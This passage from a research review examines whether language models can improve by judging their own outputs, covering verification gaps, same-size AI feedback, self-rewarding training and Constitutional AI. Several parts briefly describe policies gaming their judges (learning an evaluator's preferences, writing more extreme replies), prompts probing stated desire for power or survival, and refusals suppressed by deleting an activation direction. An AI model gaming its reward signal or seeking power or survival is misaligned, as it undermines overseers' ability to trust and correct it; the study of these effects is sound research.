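Before Song and colleagues published their results, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had reached a more discouraging conclusion. They had each model write several answers to a question and pick the best from the list, then compared its pick with an answer chosen at random from the same list. The models, now several generations old, ranged from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, and the tasks covered math, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. In 54 of 56 tests, the models' picks were not statistically significantly better than random choices. Some models did worse than random. On GSM8K, for example, the chat version of Llama-2 70B scored 42.5% with a random answer and 36.6% with its own pick.

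The difference between the pick and a random answer is a form of the generation–verification gap in which one answer gets all the weight. The table shows GSM8K results, in percentage points, for the five base models that appear in both studies. The first three columns come from Song and colleagues and the last from Jiang and colleagues.

| Base model | Probability of "Correct" | Reasoned score | Tournament | Pick from a list |
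|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | +2.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | +3.2 | +1.0 | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | +4.9 | +3.4 | +5.7 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | +5.3 | +2.1 | +4.1 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | +4.5 | +2.6 | +2.0 | +1.1 |

Every model did worst when picking from a list. The format may not be the only reason, since the prompts and samples also differed. Jiang and colleagues saw little change when they had models score answers one at a time instead.

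Much of the disagreement is about statistics. Jiang and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that models judge no better than they generate. Llama-2 70B's gain of 2.2 points on GSM8K was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Their comparison used one random answer per question, which adds noise that Song and colleagues reduced by averaging over 128 answers per question. A test that can miss a two-point gain can't show that the gap is zero, and many of the gaps Song and colleagues measured are only two to four points. The strongest models in Jiang and colleagues' study showed small gains on nearly every task.

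Jiang and colleagues also made the choice artificially easy. On trivia, they replaced a model's wrong answers with right answers to unrelated questions, and on math they multiplied or divided wrong answers by 100. The models then chose much more accurately on trivia and somewhat more accurately on math. So the choice is normally hard partly because a model tends to judge its own mistakes plausible. A benchmark with easy wrong answers would overstate how much the judge can add to training.

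Their result is also less damaging to preference training than it may seem because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a training pair needs only a better and a worse answer in the right order. A developer can take the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from a large set, which is easier than finding the single best one.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by West and colleagues, appears to show the opposite gap, with models generating better than they judge. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets. In the generation task, people rated whether the models' answers were acceptable. In the judging task, the models had to pick a reference answer from a set of candidates. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at generation and fell behind them at judging. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but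 only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

This comparison uses people as the baseline, but GPT-4 could judge worse than a person and still rank its own drafts well enough to improve on them. Most candidates in the judging task also weren't the model's own outputs, so the results don't measure the covariance that matters for training. A second experiment came closer by asking the models questions about text they had just written. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design. Errors like this are a reason for caution about any judge that has to read long outputs, but they don't show whether its verdicts would improve the policy.

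### Facts that a model can confirm but not recall

In Davidson and colleagues' terms, GSM8K and sudoku test a computational gap and Natural Questions tests a factual one. They studied factual gaps because researchers can trace them to specific training data, which is much harder for gaps in reasoning or taste.

The researchers invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They trained two model sizes from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on these sentences alone. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the models could name the cure, confirm the right cure and reject a wrong one. The verification score averaged the scores on the last two tests, so a model that said yes to everything would get 50%.

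The models learned to verify facts first, and for a while they could reliably recognize facts that they could hardly ever state. With more training, recall usually caught up, although the small Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. The training loss fell steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. This suggests that a useful gap may arise in practice when later training leaves a model unable to produce something it can still recognize.

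The effect was different when Davidson and colleagues updated a fact by replacing the answer in every training sentence. The models began stating the new answer but also kept confirming the old one. The new sentences contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. If the online shop taught its model a new refund period this way, the model might write the new period in its replies and still approve a draft containing the old one.

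Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns in commercial models from early 2026. For basketball games played around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the final score half the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it were equally good at rejecting its own wrong answers, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. But the researchers made the wrong scores by changing the real ones by up to ten points. They didn't test whether the model could reject its own wrong answers, which its weights already make likely.

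The difference between verification and recall can also be a misleading measure. The smallest GPT 5.4 model recalled almost nothing across three sets of facts and scored 39% on verification, an apparent gap of 39 points. Yet it accepted 49% of right answers and 71% of wrong ones, so using it as a filter would make a policy worse.

Davidson and colleagues explain the near-zero gap on Natural Questions by arguing that a model can neither state nor confirm a fact it has seen too rarely, and can do both for a fact it has seen often. The gap would then exist only for facts seen an intermediate number of times, so a benchmark of well-known facts could miss it. This explanation fits the questions that Qwen-2 72B answered correctly. It is less convincing for the other 59%, which the model answered incorrectly, unless it had seen nearly all of those facts too rarely even to recognize them.

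Differences between the two tests could also explain the disagreement, even if the models' knowledge was the same. Song and colleagues had base models judge their own answers without reasoning, while Davidson and colleagues gave tuned models candidate answers from outside and let them reason first. Recall matters too, because the factual gap is widest when recall is close to zero. Applying the filtering test to the invented facts partway through training would help to settle the question. So far, the evidence supports a real factual gap but not the claim that a model can use it to correct its own trivia answers.

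### Judging answers and listing them

A judge can evaluate each output itself, or it can write an answer key or a set of tests once and let a program check the outputs. The second option takes less compute when there are many outputs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models are much worse at writing the key or tests when they have to answer without reasoning first.

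One experiment gave language models 15 words and a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The models either listed all the words that fit or judged each word separately. Both methods were scored with F1, which is 1 for a perfect selection and falls when the model includes wrong words or leaves out right ones. As the Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing and from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging. The largest model still scored 0.29 higher at judging than at listing.

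The models had no trouble with the rule itself. When Chen and colleagues asked three of them to write it as a short Python function and ran the function on the words, the scores were between 0.98 and 1.00. The models were weaker at applying the rule to a whole list in one pass. With reasoning turned on, they could work through the list step by step, and the difference between judging and listing fell from 0.26 to 0.01 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.08 to 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.8. More reasoning left recall almost unchanged in the factual tests by Davidson and colleagues, because a model can't work out a basketball score that it doesn't remember.

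Test suites for code were harder to fix. Qwen2.5 72B judged program correctness with an F1 of 0.90, but only 42% of correct programs passed the tests it wrote. For a 14B model examined more closely, 70% of its test suites ran properly but specified wrong outputs. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 considerably but did not clearly improve GPT-5.1.

Such a strict test suite can still work as a filter. About 63% of the programs in the pool were correct, compared with 96% of those that the 72B model's tests accepted. Any strict filter requires extra sampling, and this one may also reduce variety, because the tests were more likely to reject correct programs written by models from other families. This suggests that the tests encode the habits of one coding style, and a policy trained on them could lose correct approaches that they reject.

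Chen and colleagues reduced wrongful rejections by discarding any test suite that rejected a program already known to be correct. For the Qwen2.5 models, the remaining suites rejected about 5% or less of correct programs, down from between 58% and 81% before filtering. But only 20% to 39% of the suites passed the filter, and the known correct program has to come from outside the loop.

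## Training on labels from a model of the same size

Filtering tests measure how much a judge could improve a policy's answers, mostly on problems with an answer key. To find out whether a policy gets better at tasks such as summarizing a post or giving advice, researchers have to train it and ask people which outputs they prefer. Lee and colleagues did this with judges no larger than the policy. Most later experiments use answer keys or other models as raters instead of people.

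### What human raters preferred

Lee and colleagues trained extra-small PaLM 2 policies on feedback from a judge of the same size, the large PaLM 2, or people. For the summarization task, raters saw a post and ranked several policies' summaries of it, without ties. Three raters assessed each of about 2,000 sets of outputs across all tasks.

Raters often prefer longer outputs, and training made the summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to 164 with the large judge. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, and used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. The table shows how often raters preferred each trained policy to the starting policy.

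| Source of feedback | Task | Win rate | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Summaries | 73% | 61% |
| Large judge | Summaries | 71% | 59% |
| Same-size judge, with a reward model | Summaries | 68% | 59% |
| Same-size judge, scoring outputs directly | Summaries | 74% | 65% |
| People | Helpful dialogue | 64% | 61% |
| Large judge | Helpful dialogue | 63% | 61% |
| Starting policy, scoring outputs directly | Helpful dialogue | 66% | not given |

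On summaries, the same-size judge did almost as well as the much larger one (68% versus 71%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and it disappeared after adjusting for summary length. The scoring method seems to have mattered more than the judge's size. When raters compared the two same-size policies side by side, they chose the one trained directly on the judge's scores 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suspect this is partly because a reward model loses some of the judge's information when it learns from labels.

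Length accounts for about half of the margin above 50% for the policy with the 68% win rate. The correction for length is rough and may also remove some real quality, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. But a developer who looked only at the raw win rates would expect too much from this kind of training.

The 66% result on helpful dialogue is the only one in the table that comes from strict self-feedback. Correcting for length made little difference to the other two policies' results on this task, so length probably doesn't explain most of the 66% either, although direct scoring could have affected reply length differently.

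Lee and colleagues also trained policies to give harmless replies. Raters found 64% of the starting policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. The AI labels came from the large judge, so the result shows that a stronger model's labels can make a small model less harmful. Because the same-size runs covered only summaries and helpfulness, the experiments don't show whether the small model could have done this with its own labels.

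### How a judge that agrees with people 63% of the time can help

The extra-small judge's labels matched people's preferences on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large judge and 50% expected by chance. In the pairwise formula, a judge's effect is proportional to 2q − 1, which is about 0.25 when q is 62.7%. If half of a policy's summaries are good, using this judge to pick one summary from each pair raises the share of good ones to 56%, compared with 75% for a perfect judge.

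A gain of six points is small, but reinforcement learning applies the judge's preferences many times. Lee and colleagues trained for eight passes over the posts, and each update started from a policy that earlier updates had improved. Weak labels can therefore add up to a large change, as long as the judge's preferences still tend to agree with people's.

The errors may also have been less harmful than one would expect from the judge's 62.7% agreement with people. On the 56% of pairs where the extra-small judge picked the same position in both orders, it nearly always picked the second. Suppose it gives the second candidate a probability of 0.9 in both orders. Averaging the two verdicts then gives each summary 0.5, which trains the reward model to score them equally. If the averaged labels on all such pairs were no better than a coin flip, the judge must have agreed with people on about 79%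 of the remaining pairs to reach 62.7% overall. Most of its uninformative verdicts would then have produced labels near 0.5, and the labels far from 0.5 would have been fairly accurate.

The reward model may have removed some of the remaining noise. After training on the extra-small judge's labels, it agreed with people on 66.4% of held-out pairs. This is higher than the judge's own agreement rate, as one would expect if some of the judge's mistakes were random and canceled out, but the comparison is loose because the two rates come from different sets of pairs.

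Agreement with people also doesn't fully predict how useful a judge is for training. Lee and colleagues tried two prompts with the large judge. The reward model trained on labels from the simpler prompt agreed with people more often (77.9% against 74.2%), but raters preferred the policy that came from the more detailed prompt.

### A frozen copy of the policy as judge

In *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that such training works because evaluating text is easier for language models than generating it, even for small models. Their first test used FLAN-T5, an older family of instruction-tuned models from Google. Each model had to write sentences using given sets of words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and people checked the results. The same model then judged whether each sentence met the requirement.

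| Model size | Acceptable sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 780 million parameters | 27% | 42% |
| 3 billion | 39% | 54% |
| 11 billion | 60% | 66% |

The two columns measure different things, although Pang and colleagues took the higher numbers on the right as evidence that evaluation is easier. A longer version of the work, *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026), defines the second column as accuracy on a yes-or-no question. Since 73% of the smallest model's sentences were bad, a judge that always answered "no" would have been right 73% of the time. It would have been right far more often than the real judge but added nothing to training.

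We can't tell from the smallest judge's 42% accuracy whether filtering with it would help or harm. If it accepted every good sentence and 79% of the bad ones, it would be right 42% of the time, and filtering would raise the share of good sentences from 27% to 32%. If it accepted half of the good sentences and 61% of the bad ones, it would also be right 42% of the time, but filtering would lower the share to 23%. When Pang and colleagues later trained each of the two smaller models on this kind of task with its own verdicts, the model's accuracy rose by only two percentage points.

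The training results on reasoning problems are better evidence. Pang and colleagues trained the 780-million-parameter model on 12 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles. A frozen copy of the starting model judged whether each of the policy's answers was correct, and the policy received a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The table gives averages over the 12 tasks.

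| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model, most likely answer | 31.2% |
| Starting model picks the best of several of its answers | 28.4% |
| Majority vote over 40 answers | 35.5% |
| Training on the model's own verdicts | 37.1% |
| Training on the true answers | 43.9% |

Self-feedback produced almost half the gain that true answers did. A majority vote over 40 answers achieved most of the self-feedback gain without a judge, reaching 35.5%. The trained model takes less compute to run because it needs only one answer.

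The second row does not fit well with Pang and colleagues' explanation. If training worked because of the model's verdicts, using those verdicts to pick an answer should have helped too, but it gave worse results than the model's most likely answer. This may be because randomly sampled answers are less accurate to begin with, so the pick could have been better than the average sample and still worse than the most likely answer. Some of the training gain may also have come from learning to give answers in a usable form. On two tasks with yes-or-no questions, the starting model scored 43.6% and 46.4%, which is worse than guessing, and training raised these scores to 52.9% and 57.1%.

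The model improved mostly on the tasks it was trained on. After training on five tasks together, it gained an average of 0.8 percentage points on five others. In the 2026 version, which added more recent models with 3 billion parameters, Pang and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 15% on GSM8K for a Llama 3.2 model and by 14% on a set of programming problems for a Qwen 2.5 model. None of these runs used an answer key in the reward. But the models had all been instruction-tuned, and people chose the questions and decided whether the judge should assess correctness or general quality.

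### The objection that better demonstrations would do the same

Developers usually fine-tune a policy on demonstrations (example answers for it to imitate) before preference training. If the demonstrations are poor, AI feedback may only be making up for them. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) argues this about open models that learned from GPT-3.5's demonstrations and then from GPT-4's preferences.

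Sharma and colleagues took instructions that users had given to ChatGPT and fine-tuned several open base models, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, on a teacher model's answers to 10% of them. For the other 90%, GPT-4 or Claude compared an answer from the teacher with one from the fine-tuned model, and they trained the fine-tuned model on these preferences with DPO. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base models on the teacher's answers to all of the instructions, without preference training. They evaluated the results with AlpacaEval, in which a model compares the tested model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model.

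When policies were fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's demonstrations, AI feedback raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points for most of them. But fine-tuning on answers from the judge, GPT-4 or Claude, did as well or better without any feedback. When the judge supplied both the demonstrations and the preferences, feedback brought "little to no benefit" over fine-tuning alone. This is surprising because the setup favored feedback. The same model, with the same prompt, labeled the training pairs and evaluated the final policies.

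Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a simulated choice among 100 actions. The teacher's actions rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Even after training on 500,000 correctly labeled pairs of its own samples, the student does worse than one that imitates the teacher, because those samples contain almost no actions as good as the teacher's. A stronger model can avoid this coverage problem by supplying good answers directly.

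The experiment compares two ways of learning from a stronger model, so it doesn't test whether a model can learn from its own ratings. In that case there are no better demonstrations to learn from, and fine-tuning a model on its own unfiltered answers mostly teaches it what it already does. Pang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on news summaries, measuring quality by BERTScore, which rates a summary's similarity to a reference summary. Fine-tuning on the model's own summaries left the score at 0.886, while training on its own ratings raised it to 0.899. The difference is small, but it came from the ratings and not from extra demonstrations.

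The objection does apply to the summarization results of Lee and colleagues. Their policy was first trained to imitate summaries from Reddit, which weren't very good. Raters preferred summaries from the policy trained with the large judge to the human-written ones 79% of the time. The same-size judge wasn't trained to imitate the Reddit summaries, so it may have been able to write better summaries than the policy. If so, fine-tuning the policy on the judge's summaries might have produced much of the same gain. The 66% result on helpful dialogue is harder to explain this way because the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

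Sharma and colleagues still expect AI feedback to work when the pairs contain good enough answers and the labels are accurate. They also found that the base model mattered more than which model wrote the answers in the pairs. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when it trained on preferences between its own answers and 68.5% when it trained on preferences between Llama 7B's answers. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. A poor result with one model is therefore weak evidence about how another would do.

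### Newer models that score their own open-ended answers

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of self-feedback on open-ended tasks. It used Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. For each prompt, the model writes four answers and compares every pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward depends on how many of these comparisons it wins. The model is also rewarded for verdicts that agree with its overall ranking of the four answers, so training changes how it judges as well as how it answers. This reward makes the verdicts more consistent, but a model that consistently preferred answers with false promises would earn just as much of it.

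Ou and colleagues added a rule to stop answers from getting longer during training. A comparison counts only if the two answers differ in length by less than about 20%, and a win counts for more when the winning answer is shorter. With the rule, summaries stayed at around 600 tokens (words or parts of words), but without it they soon grew past 1,000.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a newer version of the test, the model's length-corrected win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, and its answers became slightly shorter. GPT-4o also compared the trained model with the starting one on two other tasks, and the trained model won 62.8% of the time on news summaries and 61.5% on short stories. Its summaries grew by 12% and its stories by 21%, and these win rates are not corrected for length.

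The details of the method made a large difference. The AlpacaEval result was 54.5% without the reward for consistent verdicts and 54.0% without swapping the order of the answers. When Ou and colleagues removed the reward for good answers and kept only the one for consistent verdicts, the result was 51.5%, slightly below the starting model.

The only new data in this training were prompts from public datasets. The length rule and position swapping also came from people, since both correct biases that researchers already knew about. Alibaba's earlier training had also shaped Qwen3-8B's preferences. The main weakness is the evaluation, which used GPT models and no human raters. Ou and colleagues checked that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave similar judgments, but two models from the same company could easily share preferences that people don't have.

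Moonshot AI used self-feedback on a much larger scale in Kimi K2, its 2025 model. The model compares its own answers on tasks such as creative writing, using several sets of written criteria. One set describes the assistant's general values, another is meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote further criteria for particular kinds of instruction. When judging, the model can weigh most of these criteria against its own preferences, but developers can make some mandatory.

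K2's training loop used much more outside information than SERL's. Moonshot AI first fine-tuned the model to judge, using public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the judge on problems with checkable answers, in the hope that better judgment on those would carry over to subjective tasks. K2 is good evidence that a developer can include self-critique in a large training run. But the policy also learned from the checkable problems, so we can't tell from its overall performance how much the self-critique contributed.

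*Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge. The judge gives a single verdict on whether an open-ended answer meets a written criterion. The method is meant to extract more detailed rewards from the judge's internal computation, so that the policy can learn which parts of the answer mattered. The criteria may add outside information, because if people or a stronger model write them, the judge is partly applying their standards.

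### A same-size judge can carry a larger model's preferences

Knowing that a judge is the same size as the policy it trains reveals little about where the judge's preferences came from. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using judges from the same Qwen3 family. They started with pairs of human-written stories from Reddit and treated the one with more votes as better. A 32-billion-parameter model learned to predict these preferences from 21,000 pairs. It then labeled more stories, and the smaller judges learned from its labels.

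Raychev and colleagues compared tuned and untuned judges with 4 billion parameters, each used to train a policy of the same size. They rated the policies with Elo scores calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. When the judges gave a verdict without reasoning first, the policy trained with the tuned judge peaked at 961 and the one trained with the untuned judge at 476. The judge and policy were the same size in both runs, but the better run also depended on a model eight times larger and on thousands of Reddit votes.

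More accurate judges did not always train better policies. Judges that reasoned before their verdict agreed more often with the 32-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of stories, yet judges that answered immediately produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. With a tuned reasoning judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the untuned reasoning judge was at 542. Judges larger than the policy generally brought further gains, at least when they answered immediately. A same-size judge will therefore probably not work as well as a larger one, despite the close results on Reddit summaries.

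### Controls for outside help

A developer who wants to know whether a model improved through its own verdicts has to rule out other causes. The simplest control for demonstrations is to fine-tune the starting policy on answers from the judge, without preference training. If that works equally well, the verdicts added nothing. A second control is to run the same procedure with the judge's verdicts shuffled among the answers to each prompt. Shuffled verdicts have no systematic relation to quality, so any remaining gain must come from something else, such as learning the answer format.

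Starting data can matter in the same way. *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, an earlier method for repeated self-feedback, normally begins with fine-tuning on example answers and judgments. Ou and colleagues skipped this step when they tested the method on Qwen3-8B, and the model ended at 51.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, about one point below where it started. Self-judging alone was not enough for this method, though the test did not measure how much the missing data would have added.

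To control for judge tuning, a developer can use the unmodified starting checkpoint as the judge. If a tuned judge works better, the labels used to tune it might still have been more useful for training the policy directly. With DPO, the same preference pairs can serve either purpose.

Human preferences can also enter through the judge's prompt. Lee and colleagues compared prompts by checking the large judge's verdicts against human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task. On summaries, agreement ranged from 69.8% to 78.0% depending on the prompt. They used the best prompt for the same-size judge as well, so the human labels influenced what the policy learned even though it never trained on them. They chose the final version of each policy by having a model compare several checkpoints with the starting policy and by reading about a dozen outputs themselves. A strict test of self-feedback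 would fix the prompt and the stopping point in advance, or at least count the labels used to choose them.

Researchers need to check the length of answers even when nobody has asked for longer ones. Lee and colleagues tried another dataset of human preferences, from Stanford, and found that neither human nor AI feedback produced a meaningful improvement after they corrected for length. Correcting for length after training relies on a statistical model of how much raters like long answers. Ou and colleagues limited length during training, which makes the later comparison depend less on such a model.

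The final evaluation should use people, or at least a model that had no part in the training. When one model is both judge and evaluator, a policy can score well just by learning that model's preferences. The same problem can arise indirectly. In the story-writing experiments, the 32-billion-parameter model that supplied labels for the tuned judges also rated the final policies, which gave those judges an advantage over untuned ones. The 961 and 476 therefore measure how highly that model rated each policy, and people might see a smaller difference. Raychev and colleagues ran a limited follow-up with a different model as evaluator, and the results were inconclusive overall.

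## Using written principles to draw out value judgments

Lee and colleagues made a small model less harmful, but they used labels from a larger one. The best evidence that a model can become less harmful using its own judgments comes from experiments with written principles, where a one-sentence instruction is often enough to get a model to identify the harm in a reply it has just written.

### Constitutional AI

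Bai and colleagues began with a model that people had trained to be helpful, without any labels about harm. When asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app. They then told the same model to point out anything harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. When they told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advised against hacking.

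Each critique and rewrite followed a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. One principle covered racism and sexism, for example, and another covered whether the reply suited young children. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and rewriting on each of about 183,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

With each rewrite, the answers became more harmless but less helpful, as scored by reward models trained on human labels. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well without them, though small models did need them.

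This stage resembles strict self-feedback, since one model wrote, criticized and rewrote the answers. But the developers had partly created the gap by training the model on human labels that rewarded only helpfulness. Its default answers were therefore more harmful than they had to be, given what it knew. A model already trained to avoid harm has less to gain from the same procedure.

The reinforcement learning stage followed the RLAIF steps described at the start. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and a pretrained model chose between them using a randomly drawn principle. Under one principle, it had to choose the reply that sounded more like something Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi might say. A single reward model then learned from these 183,000 AI labels about harm and from 135,000 human labels about helpfulness.

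Labels that kept the judge's probabilities worked much better than labels that rounded them to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, its probabilities were always close to 0% or 100%, so Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the policy learned to write more extreme replies.

### How well the judge identified better replies

Bai and colleagues tested language models as judges on 438 pairs of replies that they had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their best models scored well over 90% on the 221 older pairs, so they wrote 217 harder ones, including some in which the worse reply was harmless but evasive. Larger pretrained models did better than smaller ones, and reasoning significantly improved the larger models' accuracy. Averaging over five samples of reasoning improved it slightly more. The largest model had 52 billion parameters,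 and the trend suggested that bigger ones would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

The test used a fixed set of replies and not the policy's own outputs, so it can't show that a gap exists.

The training results are stronger evidence. Crowdworkers talked with pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn. They found the models trained on AI labels considerably more harmless than those trained on human labels about harm, with little loss of helpfulness. The models trained on AI labels also explained their objections, whereas the others often gave a stock refusal.

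However, the comparison was biased toward the AI labels. The human labels were collected under earlier instructions that led workers to reward evasive replies, but for the evaluation, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Some of the AI labels' advantage therefore comes from a change in what the developers wanted rather than from better judgment. Written principles do make such a change easier, because nobody has to collect new human labels.

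Training for too long produced replies that were overly harsh or ended with reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues therefore rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction.

People supplied the principles, the worked examples in the judge's prompt, 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and the helpfulness labels, which also shaped the starting model. The principles reflected more human judgment than their length suggests, because the researchers revised them after reading the outputs.

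### A constitution with almost no content

If the results depend mostly on what the principles say, a vaguer constitution should give much worse results. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried a constitution that amounted to "do what's best for humanity", in nine wordings. A pretrained model with 175 billion parameters used it to judge about 98,000 pairs of replies. The prompts probed for traits such as a stated desire for power or survival.

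A reward model trained on these AI labels detected ordinary harmful replies better than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, even though the prompts used to produce the AI labels did not target ordinary harm. Crowdworkers rated a policy trained with this reward model and human helpfulness labels almost as harmless as one trained with the longer constitution.

A phrase about the good of humanity contains very little information about which replies are racist or dangerous, so the judge must have supplied nearly all of it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes such verdicts as evidence, drawn from the pretraining data, about what a principle's words mean. This is the best reason to think that models have usable value judgments that their default outputs don't show.

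Kundu and colleagues used the same large judge throughout and varied only the size of the reward model trained on its labels. On the subtler traits, the general principles seemed effective only when the reward model had 175 billion parameters, so this result doesn't show that the principles need a large judge.

They also cautioned that a short constitution "offloads important normative questions to an opaque AI model", so the developer knows less about which values the policy is learning.

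### Replications with 7 to 9 billion parameters

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B. The model criticized and rewrote its own answers to about 11,000 harmful prompts. Zhang fine-tuned it on most of the rewritten answers, then trained it with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs. On a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%.

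Scores on MT-Bench, a two-turn test of conversation, fell by 9.8%. Most of the loss came in the second turn, where the average dropped from 5.3 to 4.3 out of 10. The trained model also showed signs of collapse, sometimes ending a reply by wishing the user a great day over and over. Zhang traced this to the model's own rewrites, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis that the fine-tuning then reinforced.

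Zhang concludes that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models, but the experiment included just one size. Simple filtering of the rewrites might have prevented the repetition. GPT-4o labeled the preference pairs, and the model had first learned to follow instructions from GPT-4's answers, so the reduction in harm can't be attributed to self-feedback alone. Zhang didn't report results for the self-written rewrites alone.

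In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested self-critique without an outside judge or further training. They suppressed refusals in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by deleting one direction from the models' internal activations. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests, criticized its answers and rewrote them.

The two models built on Llama improved the most. One was a version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and its rewrites contained no harmful content in several categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 improved little, mostly because they failed to identify the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Llama 3.1 often identified the harm but only added a warning and kept the dangerous content.

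All four models still scored fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety. Qwen 2.5 could pick out harmful situations in those questions, but on a different test of whether actions were wrong, it almost always answered no. So a model can have relevant knowledge that a particular prompt fails to bring out. The deletion may partly explain Qwen's answers, since it lowered the model's accuracy on that test from 74% to 54%, close to chance. The rewriting prompt also included an instruction to refuse harmful requests, so the successful rewrites partly reflect the models following that instruction.

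### The latent value hypothesis

Young proposes a "latent value hypothesis" to explain why principles work: pretraining teaches a model a good deal about human values, but the model makes little use of that knowledge when it writes. Under this hypothesis, a constitution works like a search query that brings the knowledge into the judge's verdicts, and training on those verdicts connects the knowledge to the policy's outputs.

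The mathematical version represents each reply as a list of numbers, h, taken from the network's internal activations. A direction is another list of the same length. To measure how far a reply lies along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, written ⟨h, v⟩. Young assumes three directions:

- The true-value direction v* determines how good a reply is. Its quality is ⟨h, v*⟩ plus random noise for whatever the network fails to represent.
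- The generation direction w determines what the policy writes. The logarithm of a reply's probability is ⟨h, w⟩ plus a constant for the prompt.
- The constitution's direction v_c determines the verdicts. The judge tends to prefer the reply with the higher ⟨h, v_c⟩.

The reward in the KL-penalty formula is now ⟨h, v_c⟩. Taking logarithms turns the formula's multiplication into addition, so the trained policy's generation direction is w + v_c/β.

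For small steps, average quality changes by ⟨Σv_c, v*⟩/β, where Σ describes how the policy's replies vary. This is the earlier covariance condition written in terms of directions. If replies vary equally in every direction, the policy improves whenever ⟨v_c, v*⟩ is positive, which means the constitution's direction v_c and the true direction v* are less than 90 degrees apart.

Young illustrates this with a two-dimensional example in which v* is (1, 0), so only the first coordinate matters for quality. The generation direction, (0.1, 0.995), is almost unrelated to values. The table shows the effect of adding different constitutions with β set to 1. The weak constitution is an addition to Young's example.

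| Constitution | Its direction | Policy's direction after training | Value component | Value component after rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (0.10, 0.995) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good | (0.95, 0.31) | (1.05, 1.305) | 1.05 | 0.63 |
| Weak | (0.05, 0.999) | (0.15, 1.994) | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Harmful | (−0.80, 0.60) | (−0.70, 1.595) | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Young reports the rescaled figures, but average quality in this model depends on the unscaled ones. The difference shows with the weak constitution, which points less towards the true values (0.05) than the policy already does (0.10). The rescaled figure falls, but average quality still rises slightly because the added direction has a positive value component.

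Young calls ⟨v_c, v*⟩ minus ⟨w, v*⟩ the "generation–judgment gap". This gap is negative for the weak constitution, so improvement requires only a positive correlation with the true values, not a positive gap.

### Limits and harmful constitutions

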